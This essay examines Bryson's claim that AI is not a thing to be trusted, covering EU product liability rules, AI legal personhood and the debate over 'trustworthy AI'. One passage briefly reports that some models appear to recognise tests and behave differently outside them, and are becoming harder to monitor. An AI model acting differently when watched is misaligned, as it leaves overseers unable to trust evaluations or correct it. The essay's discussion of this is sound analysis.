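Auditors, unlike machines, can be punished. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after its staff destroyed documents about its client Enron. On Bryson's definition, moving trust from machines to auditors is an improvement, since an auditor is a human who can make a promise and suffer for breaking it. But auditors have reason to fear punishment only if somebody checks their work. New York's comptroller checked the city's work two and a half years after enforcement began, and the result was a critical report. The checks have to stop somewhere, and at that point people are trusting an institution, which Bryson elsewhere tells them not to do.

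### "Only that task"

Bryson also claims that people can know how likely an AI system is to perform its assigned task, "and only that task". This is reasonable for a program with one job. If a tester runs 1,000 trials without a failure, the true failure rate is probably below about 0.3%, because at that rate 1,000 trials would all succeed only about one time in twenty (0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05). The tester doesn't have to look inside the program, but the trials have to resemble real use, and the program has to behave the same way outside them.

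Both conditions are hard for a general-purpose model to meet. It has no single assigned task, since the same model may write code and answer questions about a rash, and its maker can't draw a representative sample of uses that customers haven't thought of yet. Some models also show signs of recognising tests, and models are becoming harder to monitor, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Good test results are weaker evidence about a model that may act differently outside tests.

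Bryson would probably reply that releasing such a model is a human choice that humans must answer for. This inference follows closely from the 2020 chapter, in which Bryson counts the decision that a system is ready for release among the design decisions that people make and can document. The reply defends the claim about accountability, but not the claim that knowledge makes trust unnecessary before anything goes wrong. It also exposes a weakness in the due diligence defence, since a company that ran every test known to its industry could escape liability for a failure that none of those tests would have caught. Such failures may be common with general-purpose models.

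### Liability in Europe

The European Union has since adopted a stricter rule than Bryson's on this point. Its revised Product Liability Directive, from October 2024, expressly treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If a defective program injures someone, the maker must compensate that person even if it can prove due diligence. The maker also remains liable for defects caused by its later updates or by its failure to supply updates needed for safety, which matches Bryson's demand for maintenance.

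In another respect the directive is milder. The injured person still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, whereas under Bryson's rule the maker would have to show that it did nothing wrong. The directive narrows the gap in two ways:

- A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and presumes a defect if the maker refuses.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided that the claimant shows they are likely.

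The maker may rebut either presumption. Unless a member state has removed the defence, it can also escape liability by showing that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. This defence could let makers of general-purpose models avoid some of the responsibility that strict liability would otherwise place on them.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not discrimination alone, so a job applicant rejected by biased software could not claim under it. The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 might have helped, because it dealt with claims based on fault and covered more kinds of harm. It would have let a court presume that a company had breached its duty of care if the company refused to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. This was closer to Bryson's idea that missing records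 should count against whoever ought to have kept them. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year.

### Could the machine itself be liable?

All these rules assume that a person or company is responsible for the AI system. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider eventually making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", which would themselves be responsible for making good the damage they cause, but the Commission never proposed this.

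Bryson and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant replied that year in the journal article *Of, for, and by the People*, which gives the fuller case behind the essay's remark about "the ultimate shell company". They accept that a legislature could make an AI system a legal person, since lawmakers can give some or all of a person's legal rights and duties to almost anything. But they think this would be a bad idea, because people could use the artificial person to shield themselves from liability, and those it harmed might have no effective way to hold it to account.

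This has happened with legal persons that involve no AI. The International Tin Council, an organisation of states that propped up the price of tin, ran out of money in 1985. Its creditors sued the member states, but in 1989 Britain's highest court ruled that the debts belonged to the Council alone. A company could similarly put an AI system in charge of a risky business, leave the system with little money and have victims sue it rather than the company.

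The essay's other argument against personhood is that punishment would not make a machine suffer. Companies cannot suffer either, but fines on them work largely because they hurt people. Cruise's owners lost money when it was fined, and its executives lost their jobs. If an AI legal person had human owners who could lose in the same way, its personhood would add little, except possibly protecting those owners from liability.

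A more serious counter-argument concerns future systems that pursue their own goals. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), propose giving such systems the right to hold property, make contracts and sue. They argue that a system with no rights gains nothing by cooperating with people, while one that can trade has a continuing reason to avoid conflict. On this view, a penalty can deter a system that doesn't suffer, provided it would frustrate the system's goals. Bryson's claim is about what people can build "today", so the two positions are compatible up to a point. Bryson could add that nobody has to build such systems. But if companies build them anyway, the argument from suffering gives less reason to deny them every legal right. The shell company problem would remain, since a system that cared about its property could still have too little to pay its victims.

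Some American legislators have sided with Bryson. Idaho barred legal personhood for AI in 2022, in a law that also covers animals and the environment, and Utah passed a similar ban in 2024. Neither ban settles who pays when an AI system does harm. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 came closer to Bryson's position by combining a ban on personhood with rules that make an AI system's owners, users or developers liable for the harm.

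## How has the essay been used in the debate about "trustworthy AI"?

Philosophers have used Bryson's essay mainly to argue that nobody should call AI "trustworthy", a word the European Union was then making central to its AI policy. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel of 52 advisers, published draft ethics guidelines in December 2018, a month after the essay, and the final Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI in April 2019. So Bryson was not replying to the guidelines, and her essay does not mention the group.

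The group called AI trustworthy if it is lawful, ethical and robust. According to Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020), the group's guidelines call for trust in the technology itself, in the designers and organisations behind it, and in the wider system of people and processes in which it operates. Trust in the technology is the controversial part, and Ryan notes that the group itself conceded that people don't usually ascribe trustworthiness to machines.

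The group and Bryson held similar positions on policy. Accountability is one of the guidelines' seven requirements, along with human oversight, technical robustness, privacy, transparency, fairness, and the well-being of society and the environment. A critic can agree with all seven and still object to calling AI "trustworthy".

### Borrowings and parallels

Ryan's use of the essay is the easiest to document. In his conclusion, he quotes its closing lines, in which Bryson denies that AI is "a thing to be trusted", and then recommends changing "trustworthy AI" to "reliable AI" or dropping the phrase. He also quotes Bryson's warning, from "Patiency Is Not a Virtue" rather than this essay, that blaming an artefact would "deliberately disavow our responsibility for that design".

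Sutrop (2019), in *Should We Trust Artificial Intelligence?*, complains that the guidelines do not explain what trust is and ignore how it differs from reliance. She also finds it unclear how the group chose its values, or what should happen when they conflict. Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense ‘Trustworthy AI’*, calls Bryson's arguments "seminal" and says that Sutrop builds on them. In Freiman's summary, Sutrop treats trust as two-way communication in which the trusted party expresses competence, goodwill and commitment, while reliance goes only one way. Sutrop allows talk of trust in AI only when the AI is human-like or when people really mean the individuals and institutions behind it. Bryson would presumably say that nobody should build human-like AI.

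The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group, reached a similar conclusion. In *Ethics washing made in Europe*, published days after the guidelines, he called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He also wrote that good, robust AI would make an untrustworthy company or government more effective at behaving unethically. Even so, he thought the guidelines were the best in the world on the subject.

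Metzinger's passage resembles Bryson's argument, but the resemblance is poor evidence that he was drawing on her essay. The passage does not mention peers, and the idea is much older than the essay. Freiman traces it partly to Karen Jones, who wrote in 1996 that people cannot adopt an attitude of trust towards machinery.

Other members of the group were less hostile to the word. In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* (Tagesspiegel Background, April 2020), Metzinger and fellow member Mark Coeckelbergh wrote that everybody in the debate knew of the conceptual problems with calling a technology trustworthy, but they still called the Commission's continued emphasis on trustworthiness "ethically laudable". Gry Hasselbalch, also a member, wanted to keep the word and apply it more widely. Hasselbalch and Søe argued for talking less about trust and more about trustworthiness, because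 that draws attention to developers, companies and their business models.

### Ryan's case for "reliable AI"

Ryan's argument is the most detailed of these, and it differs from Bryson's more than the quotations suggest. He takes three accounts of trust from philosophy and asks whether AI fits any of them:

- On the *rational* account, to trust is to predict. You weigh the evidence that somebody will do something, and their motives don't matter.
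- On the *affective* account, you also expect them to act out of goodwill, moved by the fact that you are counting on them.
- On the *normative* account, you expect them to do what they ought to do, and they are a proper target of blame if they don't.

The rational, affective and normative accounts of trust all require confidence, competence and vulnerability. A program that looks for tumours in scans can satisfy these conditions, since doctors may be confident in it, it may be good at the task, and patients suffer if it is wrong. So it can be trusted on the rational account. But it can't be trusted on the affective account because, Ryan argues, it feels nothing and nothing it does matters to it, even if programmers have made it imitate concern. It can't be trusted on the normative account because nobody can hold it morally responsible.

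Ryan argues that the rational account describes reliance rather than trust. He borrows an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter, in which a sexist employer treats female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. Staff who know this can predict his behaviour, so on the rational account they can trust him. Ryan thinks they merely rely on him, because he could disappoint them but not betray them. He also points out that people sign peace treaties with those who have broken their word before, which suggests that trust can go beyond the record of past conduct. He concludes that people can only rely on AI.

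This is the weakest step, because anyone who shares Gambetta's view of trust as a probability will say that the staff do trust the employer to behave, though not to mean well. *Keep trusting!* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) observes that philosophers disagree about which relationships count as trust, so examples like this cannot settle which account is right. Ryan, for example, puts a dog that tears up the couch in the same category as a broken lift, whereas Pepijn Al thinks that people can trust a dog if it responds to their trust.

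Ryan's argument doesn't depend on equality. A patient can trust a surgeon, and eBay's users can trust the company while merely relying on its website and algorithms. Most of the counterexamples to Bryson's peer premise therefore don't apply to his argument. His recommendation also differs as a result. He wants organisations that use AI to become trustworthy, while Bryson later said that people shouldn't trust corporations at all.

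A company that keeps logs and tests its products only because it fears liability is behaving like Potter's employer. By Ryan's standard, Bryson's rules could make such companies reliable without making them trustworthy. Bryson could accept this, because the rules are meant to work whatever a company's motives.

Ryan and Bryson agree that companies should answer for the learning machines they sell. Andreas Matthias argued that nobody controls such machines well enough to take responsibility for what they do. Ryan replies that companies are responsible for their products, including those that behave in ways their designers didn't intend. He accepts that this may make companies more cautious and slow them down, and he thinks it should.

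### Trust in people, or accountability?

Freiman places Bryson among those who apply trust to the humans behind the machine rather than to the machine itself, and describes her ultimate conclusion as "instead of trust in AI, we should discuss trust in humans". But the sentence Freiman quotes in support is about being able to hold people accountable when a system causes damage.

Holding a maker accountable is different from trusting it. A patient who can demand a diagnostic program's test results doesn't have to believe anything its maker says. In her own summary of the essay, Bryson writes that "trust isn't needed", which also favours accountability over trust. Freiman's reading has some basis, since Bryson hopes in the essay for more trustworthy institutions. But in that passage she is describing what people should use AI for, and she doesn't propose that people trust institutions instead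 of AI.

Freiman also attributes to Bryson both a strong and a weak version of what the article calls the anthropocentric view of trust. In the strong version, people can trust only other people and institutions. In the weak version, they can also trust technologies, but in doing so they trust the humans involved as well. Only the strong version is compatible with Bryson's claim that no one can trust AI, and even that version assumes that people should trust the humans involved.

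The distinction matters in practice because asking for trust is easier for a company than submitting to outside checks. Metzinger, whom Freiman quotes, described trustworthy AI as "a marketing narrative invented by industry". Bryson demands outside checks, and a company would need records and money to satisfy that demand. If her essay's lesson were that people should trust developers, a company could respond with a campaign about its values.

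### Defending the phrase

Zanotti and colleagues defend "trustworthy AI" by separating trust in AI from trust between people. They think the phrase is meant to cover what a measure of performance leaves out, because accuracy and resistance to attack come under just one of the seven requirements in the guidelines. Their example is software that detects skin cancer. Such programs match or beat doctors in many tests, but some do significantly worse on dark skin, and it is often impossible to reconstruct how a program reached its diagnosis.

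In their view, both kinds of trust involve reliability, an ethical element beyond reliability, and some assurance for people who are vulnerable. The ethical element between people might be goodwill or a moral obligation, while for AI it includes fairness, transparency and respect for human autonomy. An AI system therefore doesn't need goodwill to be trustworthy, and Metzinger's charge that "trustworthy AI" is nonsense no longer applies.

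They consider the objection that this might take responsibility away from humans, and that it would be better to expand "reliance" to include ethics. They answer that doing so would encourage people to treat ethics as a technical matter for designers, and that reliance does not capture the user's vulnerability. The first answer is not very convincing, because a company can just as easily treat "trustworthy AI" as a technical checklist.

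A follower of Bryson could also ask who provides the assurance. Zanotti and colleagues compare AI to a co-worker who holds a ladder while you climb it. The co-worker is obliged not to let you fall. The cancer software has no such obligation, but its maker is obliged to test it on dark skin, and a patient it misdiagnoses needs to be able to seek redress from the maker. Bryson would also resist the idea that AI needs its own concept of trust, because she wants the same rules for software "with or without AI". Zanotti and colleagues do not want separate concepts for lifts and thermostats, but they make an exception for AI because of its autonomy, its opacity and the gravity of the decisions people give it.

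Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, give a single account of trustworthiness for people and machines. They argue that being trustworthy means having a strong enough disposition to meet one's obligations, and that a machine's obligations come from its functions. A machine has a design function, which is what its designers intended it to do. It may also have an "etiological" function, which comes from a history of success. Knives, for example, exist today partly because earlier knives cut well and people benefited.

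Suppose someone designs a cancer-detection program to crash whenever it encounters a simple tumour. The program works as designed, but it fails to meet its obligations because programs of its kind continue to exist because they find tumours. Where the design function and the etiological function conflict, Simion and Kelp give priority to the etiological one. They use the same idea to explain why lists of requirements should vary between kinds of system. A credit-scoring system should be explainable, because people need to know why they were refused a mortgage, while a patient may gain little from an explanation of a complicated diagnosis.

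Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, uses YouTube's recommendation system to raise a difficulty for their account. The system's function is to keep people watching, and researchers have found that it recommends a disproportionate amount of conspiracy content. If any function can create the obligations that trustworthiness depends on, the system is perfectly trustworthy as long as it keeps people watching. Simion and Kelp could instead count only functions that involve representing the world accurately, such as finding tumours. But then they would have no obvious way to call AlphaCode, a program that writes useful code, more trustworthy than YouTube's system.

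They might reply that a function has to benefit the people who use the system. Somebody would then have to decide whose benefit counts, and Bryson would put that question to the company that chose to maximise viewing time. Carter accepts that machines have obligations in the sense that a heart ought to pump blood. Bryson could accept this too, but an obligation of this kind gives an injured person nobody to sue.

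Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, survey these disputes by treating trust as reliance plus an "extra factor", such as goodwill or commitment. They list Sutrop as the source for a "reductive account", on which people trust the designers and developers rather than the AI. Bryson doesn't fit this category well, for the same reason that Freiman's reading fails. The survey's discussion of reliance is closer to the essay. One approach it covers is computational reliabilism, which accepts that nobody can follow an algorithm's inner workings and judges the algorithm by other signs, including technical robustness and fit with established scientific practice. Bryson similarly thinks that an auditor doesn't need to scan the banker's brain. But computational reliabilism concerns whether an output is scientifically sound, and Bryson is at least as interested in who is held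 accountable if it isn't.

### Two kinds of trust, and one law

The security expert Bruce Schneier draws a distinction that would remove some of this confusion in his 2023 talk "AI and Trust", which he revised in 2025. He separates interpersonal trust, which rests on knowing somebody's character and intentions, from social trust, which lets people deal with strangers, such as a restaurant cook, because laws and technology make their behaviour predictable. Schneier fears that companies will build AI that talks like a friend, so that people extend interpersonal trust to a commercial service.

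Interpersonal trust is close to the relationship between peers that Bryson calls trust. She wouldn't use the word for social trust, which she would rather replace with inspection and liability. Schneier wants governments to create more social trust by regulating the people and companies that control AI. He and Bryson therefore recommend similar laws but describe their purpose in nearly opposite terms.

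Freiman predicted in 2022 that "reliable AI" would not catch on, because governments, investors and engineers were already using "trustworthy AI", and correcting them all would waste ethicists' limited resources. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, supports this prediction. Under Article 1, one of the Act's purposes is to promote the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, and the preamble refers to the expert group's guidelines. The Act's list of definitions does not include "trustworthy".

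The EU AI Act places its duties on people and organisations. Makers of high-risk systems must provide for logging, documentation and human oversight, and must monitor their products after sale, which is much of what Bryson asked for in 2018. A follower of Bryson would worry more about the Act's word "uptake", because a government that wants people to use AI has a reason to encourage trust whether or not anyone has earned it. The expert group had likewise presented trust as something people need if they are to enjoy AI's full benefits. For systems outside the high-risk category, the Act encourages voluntary codes of conduct that can draw on the group's guidelines. A company can describe its AI as trustworthy under such a code, and the Act sets no fine for breaking the code.
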